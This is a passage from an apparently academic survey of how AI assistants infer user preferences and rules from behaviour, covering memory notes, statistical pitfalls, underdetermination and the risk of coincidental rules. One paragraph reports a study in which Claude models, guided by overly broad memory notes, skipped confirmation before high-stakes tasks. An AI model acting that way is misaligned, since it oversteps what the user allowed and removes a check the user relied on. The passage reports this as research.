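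Showing the model the user's earlier texts worked better than either method, at about 84%. This supports Maes and Kozierok's old argument that an assistant loses detail when it condenses cases into rules. The examples were better at conveying overall form, such as the style of a tweet, while written descriptions were better at conveying tone. Combining examples and descriptions reached about 88%, and 16 human judges preferred the combination to examples alone in 69% of comparisons. Descriptions are much shorter, though, and a user can correct one without rewriting old emails.

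Tests with simulated users may overstate how well all these methods work. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of Gao and colleagues' experiment twice, first with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 people. The assistant either learned nothing, saw the user's last five edits as examples or kept a running list of inferred preferences. With simulated users, both ways of learning beat no learning after a single edit and then levelled off. The human participants each revised ten summaries for children or for busy managers, and only the group with the running list had less to change at the end than at the beginning. All eight people in that group seemed to have simply cut sentences out, so Gröner and Chiou hesitate to call the method better.

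A language model can describe a user's edit without turning it into an instruction. After a person cut a summary down, GPT-4o added to its running list that "the user shortened the summary significantly". The entry was accurate but gave no target length, and later summaries were no shorter. A simulation can easily hide this fault because simulated users give the model less reason to learn brevity. Their summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for those written by people.

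Other systems let the user correct the inferred preference itself. *Promptile* (2026) describes a tool that suggests fragments of preferences from a user's earlier prompts and records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises them. If the user keeps rewriting a type of preference, the tool keeps the new version. If the user often rejects a fragment in a particular situation, the tool ranks it lower in similar cases, in effect learning a limit on when the rule applies.

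In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), a model turns observations of the user's activity on a computer, such as screenshots, into statements about the user, each with a confidence score. Repeated searches for trails in Colorado and visits to outdoor equipment shops might produce "User enjoys outdoor activities, and is interested in hiking in Colorado". A visible wedding invitation supports "User is invited to friend's wedding" with full confidence, because the model hardly has to guess. Even statements with high scores are facts about the user, not instructions.

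### Memory notes

CIPHER stores something after every round and follows a fixed procedure to choose what to retrieve. Many current assistants leave more of these decisions to the model. When something seems worth keeping, the model writes a memory note, which is text about the user that it reads in later sessions.

Anthropic describes one such mechanism in its documentation for Claude Code, an assistant for programmers. The model keeps notes on the user's role and working preferences, corrections, approaches the user has confirmed, current projects and where to find outside information. It decides what to save based on whether the information would be useful in a future conversation. The notes are ordinary text files that the user can read, edit or delete. At the start of each conversation, the program loads the first 200 lines of an index file, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is less.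 The model opens the detailed notes only when it needs them, so a rule stored there has no effect until then.

A note can state both the condition and the action of a rule in words. "Decline the sales call on Thursdays in term time" has a condition that people can read, unlike CIPHER's vectors. But nothing forces the model to include the condition, and Anthropic describes the notes as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action whatever the model decides, the user has to set up a hook, a small program that runs at a fixed point.

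A note records what the model took from a user's remark, without the full conversation that a stored transcript preserves. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps notes until the user or the model removes them. An inferred rule can therefore outlast the evidence for it, and a user who later doubts a note may be unable to check what it was based on.

Notes can also influence a model more than the conversations they come from. Liang and colleagues tested this using sessions in which users had asked an assistant to stop seeking confirmation during a minor chore. They later gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 simulated tasks with much higher stakes, where the right course was to ask or check first. The models skipped this step in less than 1% of cases without any memory, in 10% to 60% with the transcript, depending on the model and the kind of task, and in 35%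 to 81% with their own note, which was usually broader than what the user had said. The gap between note and transcript was widest on tasks with a single item. When the model had to carry out a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, the transcript had about as much effect as the note.

### What a program should count

A clear sentence is enough for some rules, but others require the assistant to calculate something or keep a tally, which a sentence doesn't do. *Harness Evolution as Learning* (Gan, Gong and Liu, 2026) compares the two kinds of rule using a benchmark called AppWorld-P. It extends AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, payment and other applications in which a model carries out everyday tasks. AppWorld-P gives the user a set of preferences, each with a small program that determines when the preference applies and checks the assistant's recorded actions against it.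 The score is the violation rate, the share of applicable cases in which the assistant violated the preference.

The first experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5 with fixed weights. The assistant followed two preferences almost perfectly once the prompt stated them. One was to sign text messages with the user's first name, which the assistant never did without any memory and always did with the instruction. The other was to write payment notes in a format with the date, a short summary and a code that depended on whether the dollar amount was odd or even. Stating this preference reduced its violation rate from 1.00 to 0.07.

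The other three preferences required a longer calculation or information from the past. The table compares a description in the prompt with two kinds of help from a program. In the first, the program rejected wrong attempts without giving the answer and let the model try up to three times. In the second, the program worked out the answer.

| Preference | Stated only | Program rejects errors | Program calculates |
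|---|---|---|---|
| End each text message with a checksum based on its length | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Pay with the user's habitual card | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Include the running total paid to the recipient | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The habitual card is the closest to an inferred rule. The assistant had a log of 20 earlier payments, which recorded the card used and whether the user had accepted it, but never which card the user would have preferred. The program calculated, for each card,

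acceptance rate = payments the user accepted ÷ payments made with that card,

and put the card with the highest rate into the prompt. The assistant then made no errors.

The 0.78 failure rate for the stated rule is limited evidence about language models. The description told the model to use the habitual card but didn't identify it, and with four or five cards to choose from, a random guess would fail 75% to 80% of the time. Three guesses without repetition would fail in 25% to 40% of cases, and the rejecting program's failure rate was in that range. A fairer comparison is the condition in which the model received the whole log and had to find the pattern by reading it. The model did better there than with the description alone, but still not reliably.

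Gan and colleagues explain the difference by treating the language model as a mixture of behaviours acquired in training. In their account, text in the prompt changes the weight of each behaviour but adds no new ones, whereas a program can alter the action itself. They prove that if the behaviour the user wants is not one of the possible mixtures, and every mixture does measurably worse, no wording of the prompt can make the model do as well. The proof assumes that the text shifts the weights in the same way for every task, which is a strong simplification.

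The practical lesson doesn't depend on the proof. In the card example, the program did the counting, and the language model could do the rest because "pay with this card" is as easy to follow as an instruction to sign a message. An assistant that infers rules from behaviour could work in the same way, with a program keeping the tallies and a language model putting the result into words and recognising when it applies. The checksum example shows what happens when the model still has to do part of the calculation. The program gave the correct checksum for the previous message, but the model had to write the new message, and the checksum changed if the length did.

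The experiment leaves open how a model would know what to count and how it would interpret the result. Gan and colleagues wrote a separate program for each preference, so they knew in advance what to count. They also allowed the model only one action at a time, with every value spelled out, so it couldn't write a program of its own. Many current assistants can write and run code and might build the tally themselves, but they would first have to suspect that the card matters. In the benchmark, the user's usual card was also by definition the one they wanted, but a real user's most frequent choice may have some other explanation. In the declined-meetings example, even with a perfect tally, the language model would still have to choose between the sales team and the Thursday slot as the explanation.

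## Why the same behaviour fits many different rules

A user has declined five meeting invitations. All five came from sales, were for a Thursday and started at 16:00 or later, and no other invitation had any of these features. Nothing in the record shows which of the three matters to the user. This is an example of underdetermination, in which several rules fit every observation but disagree about cases that haven't come up yet. A better learning method would not solve the problem, because the record lacks the information needed to choose between the rules.

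### Seven rules, one record

Apriori returned seven rules for the declined meetings, using sender, day and hour alone or in combination. All seven score the same on any measure that counts only matches. The table applies them to four invitations that the user has not yet received.

| Decline if the invitation is | Sales, Tuesday 11:00 | Finance, Thursday 10:00 | Finance, Monday 16:00 | Finance, Thursday 16:00 |
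|---|---|---|---|---|
| from sales | decline | accept | accept | accept |
| on a Thursday | accept | decline | accept | decline |
| from 16:00 | accept | accept | decline | decline |
| from sales, on a Thursday | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| from sales, from 16:00 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| on a Thursday, from 16:00 | accept | accept | accept | decline |
| from sales, on a Thursday, from 16:00 | accept | accept | accept | accept |

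All seven rules have perfect scores, but they often disagree about whether to accept an invitation. If sales sends it, they give the same answer in only 2 of the week's 45 slots, the last two on Thursday. For any other sender, they all accept in 28 slots and disagree in the other 17.

These seven are only the rules that the log's features can express, so none of them mentions the school term. Countless contrived rules, such as "decline the sales call until the end of next month and accept it afterwards", also fit the twenty invitations, though people dismiss them at once. An assistant that settles on one rule is therefore always relying on something besides the record.

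### Simplest, narrowest or most probable

A common policy is to choose the simplest rule, the one with the fewest conditions. Here three rules have one condition each, so they tie. Simplicity also depends on how the log describes a meeting. If the calendar stored day and hour as one field, "Thursday at 16:00" would be a single condition, just like "from sales". Each condition excludes some cases, so an assistant that prefers fewer conditions acts in more cases on the same evidence, as happened in WATSON.

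The opposite policy is to take the narrowest rule, which here has all three conditions. It declines only the kind of invitation that the user has already declined, so it seldom refuses anything by mistake, but the user has to decline the finance meeting on Thursday at 16:00 personally. This policy makes sense when a wrong action does more harm than a missed one, as it usually does when an assistant turns people down on someone's behalf. However, the policy doesn't set a limit on how narrow the rule can get. An assistant could keep adding conditions, such as the call's title or its exact date, until the rule covered only the five past invitations.

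Bayes's rule offers a way to weigh the candidates against each other:

P(rule | record) ∝ P(rule) × P(record | rule).

The prior, P(rule), is how plausible the rule was before any observations. An assistant that knew that people's refusals depend on the hour more often than on the sender could give rules about the hour higher priors. The likelihood, P(record | rule), is how probable the record would be if the rule were true. If all the rules that fit the record have the same likelihood, Bayes's rule eliminates the rules that don't fit and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

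### The size principle

Rules that fit the same examples can still differ in likelihood if the examples are random draws from the cases that the true rule covers. If a rule covers k slots, each slot has a probability of 1/k, and a particular series of n independent draws has a probability of (1/k)ⁿ. A rule that covers fewer slots gives each of them a higher probability, so the smallest rule that fits all the examples has the highest likelihood, and its advantage grows with each new example. Psychologists call this the size principle and use it in models of how people generalise.

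| Rule | Slots covered | Probability of five given slots |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday from 16:00 | 2 | (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 |
| Thursday | 9 | (1/9)⁵ = 1/59,049 |
| From 16:00 | 10 | (1/10)⁵ = 1/100,000 |

The five refusals therefore favour "Thursday from 16:00" over "Thursday" by (9/2)⁵, or about 1,845 to 1, and over "from 16:00" by (10/2)⁵, or 3,125 to 1. If the three rules started out equally probable, the narrowest would reach about 70% after one refusal and 99.9% after five. It gains so much because, if the user declined everything on Thursdays and the refusals came from random Thursday slots, all five would be unlikely to fall in the last two hours of the day. Even an assistant that initially thought "Thursday" a hundred times more probable would favour the narrower rule by about 18 to 1 after the five refusals.

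People seem to use this kind of reasoning. *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) found that they followed the size principle more often when the task made it explicit that the examples came from the category in question, but even then they didn't follow it consistently.

The calculation fails for the calendar because the assistant sees only the invitations that arrive. The sales team chose Thursday at 16:00, and the user only answered. Given the twenty invitations, each of the three rules predicts all twenty answers with certainty, so each has a likelihood of 1, and the odds of 1,845 to 1 and 3,125 to 1 both become even. The concentration of refusals late on Thursday is evidence about the sales team's timetable. A user who declined everything on Thursdays would have left the same record, since no other Thursday invitation came.

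The exponent is also wrong. Once the sales team had set a weekly call at that hour, the other four invitations followed automatically, so the five count as one draw at most. Even if that draw had been random, the odds favouring the narrowest rule would be only 4.5 to 1 and 5 to 1, and its probability would stay at about 70% however many weeks the call continued. An assistant that counted each week as new evidence would grow more confident every Thursday without learning more about the rival rules. It also can't compare "from sales" with the other rules this way, because that rule's size depends on how many different invitations the sales team might have sent, which the calendar doesn't record.

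The size principle is better justified when the user picks examples in order to teach. Someone who wanted the assistant to decline everything on Thursdays would be unlikely to choose five late-afternoon calls as examples. Users could teach Maes and Kozierok's mail agent with invented messages, but an ordinary log contains no examples chosen for teaching.

### What a person does and what they want

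The rival rules so far have all assumed that the refusals express a wish. Müller (2004), in *Can user models be learned at all?*, distinguishes between the user's interest, the action they choose to serve it, and the system's interpretation of what it observed. For example, an online shop treats a bestseller bought as a birthday present as a sign of the buyer's own taste. A reader who leaves an article open during a coffee break appears to find it absorbing. Müller suggests a pessimist would conclude that machine learning in this field imitates users' behaviour without modelling the users.

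It might seem that enough observation would eventually close this gap. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it would not. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out what a person values from what they do. The argument has six steps:

1. A person's behaviour has two sources. The reward function R scores each action in each situation by how much the person values it. The planner p is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy π, which is what the person does in every situation, so p(R) = π.
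2. Suppose the assistant already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that have never arisen. Further observation then can't help.
3. Every reward function is compatible with this behaviour. For any R at all, there is a planner that produces π, namely one that ignores R and produces π regardless.
4. A preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Since p and R together determine π, no explanation can be much shorter than a description of π itself. But three absurd explanations are hardly longer than that. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by reflex. In another, they want exactly what they do, and do it perfectly. In the last, they want the reverse of what they do and always choose the worst option.
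5. Simplicity can't distinguish the person's true values from their exact opposite either. If p and R are the correct pair, one can reverse the sign of every value in R and use a planner that reverses it back. The behaviour is identical, and the description is only slightly longer.
6. The correct explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify how strongly each bias affects this person, and which of their choices count as mistakes.

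An assistant therefore has to add assumptions about what people value or how they reason, and it can't get these from behaviour alone. The claim that the correct explanation is more complex remains a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive a person's values from their behaviour. The mathematical results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since an artificial one could give the correct explanation the shortest program. But the reversal alone shows that simplicity isn't enough to identify what a person wants.

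Someone who leaves a difficult colleague's messages until the evening may prefer to wait, or may be trying to stop putting things off. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up paper, notes that if two scientific theories always make the same predictions, either can be used for predicting. Similarly, an assistant that only predicted the user's replies could use either explanation. But an assistant that holds the messages until 18:00 helps a user who prefers to wait and makes things worse for one who is trying to stop putting things off.

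### Replies to the argument

No sensible designer would consider the possibility that users want the opposite of everything they do, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that dismissing it is itself an assumption, of a kind they call normative. They don't regard their result as a reason for despair. They note that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so people must share many such assumptions. A language model may well absorb many of them from human writing, which would explain why it seldom proposes a fully reversed set of values. Procrastination is harder to interpret, because people who know someone well can disagree about whether a delay is a preference or a failing.

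Researchers have tried several assumptions about how people reason. The formula for P(c) given earlier assumes that people choose what they value more often than what they don't, with random errors. With β above zero, this excludes the reversed explanation. But it can't represent errors that follow a pattern, so it treats a mistake someone makes every day as a preference. Other methods build in particular biases, such as short-sighted planning or giving too much weight to the present, and infer the bias and the preferences together. These methods can represent a procrastinator if the designers have allowed for procrastination, but otherwise the assistant may be confidently wrong about what that person wants.

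A more technical reply is to change how simplicity is measured. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Neither does limiting the complexity of the reward function or the planner, because one of the two is trivial in each absurd explanation. Requiring both to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd explanations, but not a combination that uses one of them for half of all situations and another for the rest.

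It may also be possible to look at how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the one pair that beats her. She calls in both cases, though her wishes are opposite. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether she calls when she is likely to win or when she is likely to lose, provided the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean. A calendar assistant cannot inspect its user's reasoning in this way.

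When a user's behaviour fits several rules, the assistant can ask which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's views of their own rationality could resolve this kind of ambiguity, because those views shift with things as trivial as the order of the questions, and people overlook their own biases. This is a serious objection to recovering everything a person values, but learning a standing instruction requires much less. A user can answer "Should I decline anything on Thursdays at 16:00?" without a theory of their own rationality. An answer is still a piece of behaviour, so the assistant has to assume that people mostly say what they want, but that is far easier to accept than the assumption that people want whatever they do.

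### Pointing at the feature that matters

In the mid-1990s, David Maulsby and Ian Witten built a learning program called Cima that let users supply some of the missing information as they worked. Their paper *Learning to Describe Data in Actions* describes a user who wants an assistant to pick out local telephone numbers, those with the area code 617, from a file of addresses. Without guidance, Cima learns as follows:

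1. The user selects 243–6166 and chooses "I want this" from a menu. Cima forms a rule that matches only that number.
2. The user selects 220–7299. Cima widens the rule to any three digits followed by four.
3. Cima correctly predicts the next number, then wrongly suggests 255–6191, which has the area code 403. The user rejects it.
4. Cima has been looking only at the selected text, where no general pattern separates the three good numbers from the bad one. It falls back on three rules, one for each good number.
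5. Because it needed so many rules, Cima examines the surrounding text and finds that all the good numbers follow "617".

The user can shorten this process by highlighting the area code along with the first example and choosing "Look at this". Cima then learns the right rule after two examples, without making a wrong suggestion. With or without this hint, it misses local numbers typed without an area code.

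Pointing is ambiguous too. If a user who is sorting mail points at "pattie" in the sender's address, they may mean that name or any name in the same position. Cima keeps both interpretations and lets the examples decide between them. To build a rule, it adds one feature at a time and ranks the possible features by a series of tests, moving on to the next test only if there is a tie. The first is whether the user has marked the feature as relevant, and a feature the user has explicitly confirmed counts for more than one they have only pointed at. The second is a statistical score,

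P(class | feature) × P(feature | class),

which is high if the feature occurs in most of the positive examples and few others. Later tests include how useful the feature is for the action, how noticeable it is, and a setting that prefers either general or specific values. If there is still a tie, Cima chooses arbitrarily.

In the declined-meetings example, "from sales", "on a Thursday" and "from 16:00" each score 1 × 1 = 1, the highest possible, so Cima would have to rely on the later tests to choose between them. But if the user pointed at the day and hour while declining the first call, Cima would put both into the rule, because it requires a rule to include the features a user suggests. Pointing can therefore resolve an ambiguity that a larger log of the same weekly call never would. The user couldn't point to the school term, though, because it doesn't appear on the invitation.

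Users could also give Cima hints in words, which it looked up in a thesaurus. When a user said "it follows my area code", Cima didn't recognise "area code" and inferred that the rule was to pick numbers that follow a closing bracket. This rule was too broad, and Cima narrowed it only after the user rejected a wrong suggestion. A current language model would interpret that hint correctly, and would probably do the same with "I have to collect my child".

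Maulsby and Witten tested Cima on records of an earlier experiment in which people had taught an assistant called Turvy, played by a hidden researcher. Given the same examples and hints, Cima reached 95% of Turvy's accuracy. But on average, it did not learn significantly better with hints than from examples alone. Some users had given hints without referring to a particular example, and Cima applied these too broadly, which produced rules with too many conditions. The researcher playing Turvy had apparently taken such hints more narrowly without noticing. Maulsby and Witten changed Cima to prefer the features in these hints rather than require them.

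### Whether language models notice a gap

An assistant will ask for a hint only if it recognises that the record leaves the answer open. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested a simpler version of this ability. Four models from 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B) were given explicit rankings of up to 200 items and asked questions such as where an item ranks or which of two items a person prefers. Some rankings settled the answer, but others were incomplete or did not cover the comparison, and in those cases the only correct response was that the answer could not be determined.

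All four models did much worse on the open questions, with accuracy close to zero in several settings. They did best when they only had to notice that an item was missing from a list, and worse when nothing was visibly missing but the information still didn't settle the question. For example, if someone ranks four items A, B, C and D from best to worst, the ranking doesn't show whether they would rather have A and D together or B and C together. On such comparisons, the models almost always chose the set with the best single item, even when that set held one item and the other held twenty. They seldom said they were making an assumption. Hosseini and colleagues counted an answer as wrong even if the model stated its assumption, but the gap in accuracy was essentially the same when they counted those answers as correct.

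In another task, the models received pairwise comparisons and had to work out whether these linked two items in a chain, as "A over B" and "B over C" link A to C. Claude and Gemini tended to be overconfident and give a definite answer when no chain existed, sometimes by counting how many comparisons each item had won. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often made the opposite error, stopping their search too early and reporting that the comparisons didn't settle the answer when they did. A calendar assistant that made the first error would adopt unwarranted rules, while one that made the second would ask unnecessary questions.

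Small changes to the prompt helped in some tasks. Adding "if known" to the question made the models more likely to report that information was missing, and adding a multiple-choice option for insufficient information helped most. But in the task with chains, Claude also chose this option when the answer was settled. Worked examples and explicit instructions not to make assumptions did not reliably correct the models' judgement.

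When the models could write code, they no longer made the errors that came from long lists. But they got every open comparison between sets and every open ranking question wrong, because they wrote their assumption into the program. Gan and colleagues' programs improved results by counting what a model could not count reliably, but counting cannot determine a preference that the user never expressed.

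The study covered stated rankings, so it doesn't measure how often a model would overlook a tie between rules it had inferred from behaviour. Newer models may also do better. Still, noticing such a tie seems harder than noticing a gap in a ranking, because the model first has to think of the other rules that fit the behaviour. CIPHER, for example, never prompted the model to do this. For simple logs, a program can do it instead by keeping every rule that fits, then ask the user whenever those rules give different answers for a new invitation. In the declined-meetings example, the assistant would then decline the weekly call without asking, but ask about a finance meeting in the same slot.

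## How coincidences turn into rules

The sales team, Thursday and the late hour all match the user's refusals because they belong to the same weekly call. Other features can match by luck. Suppose the assistant also logs when each invitation arrived, and all five that the user refused happened to arrive before noon. "Decline whatever arrives before noon" then fits the refusals just as well as "decline calls from sales" does. The match between arrival time and refusal is a coincidental pattern, meaning that it arose by chance and will not persist, and an assistant that turns it into a rule has overfitted.

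An assistant looking for a rule behind a handful of cases usually compares them with everything in the log. Any particular feature is unlikely to fit the cases by chance, but the more features the assistant checks, the more likely it is that at least one will.

### Forty irrelevant features

Suppose the log holds 40 yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with the user's decisions, each true of half of all invitations. The probability that a given feature is true of all five refused invitations is

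(1/2)⁵ = 1/32,

and the probability that at least one of the 40 is true of all five is

1 − (1 − 1/32)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.72.

If the assistant also considers features absent from all five cases, such as an attachment, the probability rises to 92%. More cases quickly reduce this risk.

| Cases the feature has to match | Chance for one feature | Expected matches among 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 refusals | 1/32 | 1.25 |
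| 10 refusals | 1/1,024 | 0.04 |
| 5 refusals and 15 acceptances | 1/1,048,576 | 0.00004 |

In the last row, a feature has to be true of every refused invitation and false of every accepted one. An assistant that learns only from refusals, corrections or complaints can't apply the second test, which helps rule out coincidences.

Combining features removes much of it too. "Before noon, with an attachment" is true of only a quarter of invitations, so all fifteen acceptances can easily fall outside it. If a condition uses k features and can require each to be present or absent, the expected number of accidental rules that separate all 20 cases is

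C(40, k) × 2ᵏ × (1/2ᵏ)⁵ × (1 − 1/2ᵏ)¹⁵,

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from 40. This comes to 0.00008 for one feature, 0.04 for two, 0.33 for three and 0.53 for four. An assistant that tries every condition of up to four features, about 1.5 million in all, will on average find 0.9 rules that fit the whole record perfectly and mean nothing.

### Why weekly meetings break the calculation

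These figures assume that a feature's value on one invitation is independent of its value on the others. Recurring events break this assumption, as they did for the size principle. Instances of the sales call probably share an organiser, title, length and guest list, so the five refusals amount to one independent observation. An irrelevant feature that stays the same every week has a 1/2 chance of matching all five, so about 20 of 40 such features will.

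Repetition weakens the evidence from the acceptances in the same way. If the fifteen accepted invitations came from three weekly meetings over five weeks, the record would contain only four independent cases. The expected number of features that separate the refusals from the acceptances would rise from 0.00004 to 40/2⁴ = 2.5. An assistant should therefore count series of meetings, not invitations, when judging how much evidence it has.

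The 72% also depends on the features being independent, which is doubtful. Meetings with many guests, for example, may also tend to have a video link. When features overlap in this way, the expected number of accidental matches stays the same, but the assistant more often finds either none or several at once.

### Correcting for the number of rules tried

Statisticians call this the problem of multiple testing. Webb (2007), in *Discovering Significant Patterns*, examines it for association rules and similar methods. If a test accepts a meaningless rule with probability κ, the probability of accepting at least one after n independent tests is

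1 − (1 − κ)ⁿ.

The 72% is the case where κ is 1/32 and n is 40. At the conventional threshold of 0.05, it would be 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of candidate rules. To keep the risk of adopting any false rule at 5% with 40 candidates, the assistant would test each at a threshold of 0.05/40 = 0.00125. Webb's experiments use Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability, or p-value, of a match at least this close if the feature had no bearing on the answers. Five refusals can fall among twenty invitations in C(20, 5) = 15,504 ways, and only one of these matches the five invitations that have the feature exactly. A perfect match therefore has a p-value of 1/15,504, or about 0.00006, which is below the threshold.

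The rule would still pass if the assistant had tested up to 775 candidates. But if the assistant had searched 1.5 million combinations, it could not adopt any rule from this record, because twenty cases cannot produce a low enough p-value. Webb's guarantee also holds only if the records are independent draws from the same source. If the twenty invitations are really four recurring meetings, the lowest possible p-value is 1/4, and no rule passes even without correcting for the number of candidates.

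Even with a large log, a program that tests many possible rules needs to correct for how many it tests. Webb generated 100 datasets of 10,000 records, each with 100 yes-or-no variables set at random. With up to four variables in a condition, there were about 12 billion possible rules. Using an ordinary test at the 5% level, the program found 1,000 rules, the most it was allowed, in every dataset, and all of them were false. When Webb divided the 5% by the number of possible rules, the program found none.

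The correction for multiple testing has to cover every rule the program considered, including those it never formally tested. Webb criticises an earlier system that first discarded rules with weak associations and then corrected only for the number left. Those rules had been selected from a much larger group for their strong associations, some of which could have arisen by chance, so the correction was too small. The correction is hard to apply to a language model, because a model that reads a month of history and proposes one rule may have passed over others that nobody can count.

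Minimum support and confidence, which WATSON relied on, are poor substitutes for a statistical test. *A tutorial on statistically sound pattern discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2018) gives an extreme example from a standard dataset on forest vegetation. In all of the 197 million rules that ranked highest by these measures, the condition made the outcome less likely. This can happen whenever the outcome is common. If a user accepts 95% of all invitations but only 85% of those from finance, "from finance → accept" passes a confidence threshold of 80%, even though the user accepts invitations from finance less often than others.

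Statistically sound pattern discovery replaces such thresholds with proper tests and controls the risk of false rules. Webb also compares each rule's full condition with versions that leave out one part, and rejects the rule unless every part improves it. Otherwise, a program could generate endless rules with irrelevant parts. For example, if people who drink tea are more likely to drink coffee, then people who drink tea and wear shoes are too. WATSON removed such rules with a fixed cut-off, whereas a test takes into account how many cases the difference is based on.

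Strict testing also rejects true rules. In one simulation, Webb made an outcome 80% likely when four other variables were all true and 48% likely otherwise, which created 83 true rules. With 1,000 records, every method found fewer than one of these rules on average, and the best method needed 64,000 records to find 82. A user who receives four invitations a week would take almost five years to supply 1,000 records. Strong, simple rules need far less data. In another simulation, the corrected test found about 31 of 40 true rules from 250 records when the search covered only single-feature conditions. This fell to 27 when the search included conditions with up to five features, because the larger search required a stricter threshold.

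### Testing on later data

An assistant can also look for rules in one set of data and test them on another. Webb's version splits the records in half, searches the first half and tests the resulting rules on the second. The correction for multiple testing then has to cover only the rules tested on the second half, however many candidates the program considered earlier. The correction therefore works even when nobody knows which candidates a language model considered and rejected, provided the model has not seen the second half.

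With so few candidates, Webb can also use the Holm procedure, which is less strict than Bonferroni but gives the same guarantee. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the lowest with 0.05/n, the next with 0.05/(n − 1), and so on until one fails. The assistant adopts the rules that passed.

To test a rule on later data, a calendar assistant mostly has to wait for new invitations, and the user has to keep declining meetings personally in the meantime. Suppose the user receives four invitations a week and refuses one, always as the candidate rule predicts. A single candidate would pass Fisher's test at the 5% level after two weeks. With a Bonferroni correction, a candidate would need three weeks if it were one of seven, and four weeks if it were one of 40.

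The later invitations have to be for new meetings, because further instances of the same weekly call would repeat its organiser and title, and a rule based on an accidental match with either could easily pass. A genuine rule can also fail if the user's schedule changes between the two periods, as CAP's rules did between semesters. Waiting longer will not filter out correlations that persist with more data.

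### Penalties for complexity

Another remedy is to make complicated rules harder to adopt, for example by measuring how much information a rule saves. Without a rule, recording which five of the twenty invitations the user refused takes log₂(15,504), or about 14 bits. A rule that fits perfectly makes this list unnecessary, but specifying the rule also takes bits. Picking one of 80 single-feature conditions (40 features, present or absent) takes about 6 bits, so the rule saves about 8. Picking one of the 1.46 million four-feature conditions takes more than 20 bits, so even a four-feature rule that fits perfectly takes more bits to specify than the list it replaces.

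Webb (2008), in *Layered Critical Values*, applies a similar idea to multiple testing. The standard correction treats all candidates alike and may discard many true rules, so he sets different thresholds for different parts of the search. For the declined meetings, an assistant could reserve half of the 5% risk for the 80 single-feature conditions. The threshold for each would be 0.025/80, or about 0.0003, and a perfect match would pass again, even though the assistant had also searched 1.5 million combinations. Webb found that this approach produced more discoveries while still controlling the risk of false ones.

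Like any preference for simple rules, a complexity penalty can remove conditions that a rule needs. It would tend to remove "in term time", for example, unless the log contained enough holiday invitations to show that the condition matters.

### When a coincidence is evidence

Statistical tests of this kind treat all features alike, but people give some features more weight than others. Most would take a run of refusals late in the day more seriously than a run of refusals from organisers whose surnames begin with B. In *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007) explain why this can be rational. They define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the theory a person currently favours, but not necessarily by enough to overcome the alternative's low prior probability.

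Two of their examples come from London. During the cholera outbreak of 1854, the physician John Snow found that the victims' addresses clustered around a water pump on Broad Street, which strengthened his conviction that infected water spread the disease. In the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were falling in clusters. R. D. Clarke, who worked for an insurance company, later divided 144 square miles of south London into small squares and counted the bombs in each. The 537 bombs were spread as if they had fallen at random.

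Griffiths and Tenenbaum reject the common view that a coincidence is simply an unlikely event. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024, but so does any other sequence of ten tosses. Ten heads are striking because another explanation, such as a two-headed coin, would make them far more likely. In terms of odds, Bayes's rule states this as

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

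The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observations under the new explanation divided by their probability under the old one. Suppose the twenty invitations are independent and a feature matches the five refusals exactly. The match is certain if the user follows a rule about that feature and has a probability of 1/15,504 if the refusals are unrelated to it, so the likelihood ratio is 15,504.

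Two rules can fit the record equally well and still have very different prior odds. If the odds that this user has a rule about late meetings were 1 to 100 beforehand, they become 155 to 1 in favour, and the assistant has good evidence for the rule. If the odds of a rule about surnames beginning with B were 1 to a million, they rise only to about 1 to 64, and the match is probably still a coincidence. Recurring events weaken the case for both rules because they are not independent. With only four independent meetings, the likelihood ratio falls to 4, and the odds of even the late-meeting rule are only 1 to 25.

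The Bonferroni correction requires stronger evidence for every candidate rule as the number of candidates grows, regardless of how plausible each one is. Dividing a fixed amount of prior belief equally among the candidates has a similar effect, because each additional candidate leaves less for the others. With sensible priors, an assistant can instead require little evidence for plausible rules and a great deal for odd ones, but it will then be slow to learn a real but unusual habit.

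Griffiths and Tenenbaum found in experiments that people judge the strength of coincidences accurately, and concluded that people go wrong by overestimating how plausible a new cause is. *Coincidences*, another psychology paper, argues that any rational mechanism for learning causes will produce the experience of coincidence. On either account, an assistant shouldn't ignore coincidences, because some are the first sign of a real rule. It can treat the possible rule as tentative until more evidence arrives.

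A language model may be better at this than the older programs, because its training text includes many accounts of why people turn down meetings. But the same training could lead it to find a reason for almost anything. If all the refused invitations arrived before noon, it might infer that the user dislikes interruptions in the morning. That would be the mistake Griffiths and Tenenbaum describe in people.

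### Winnow

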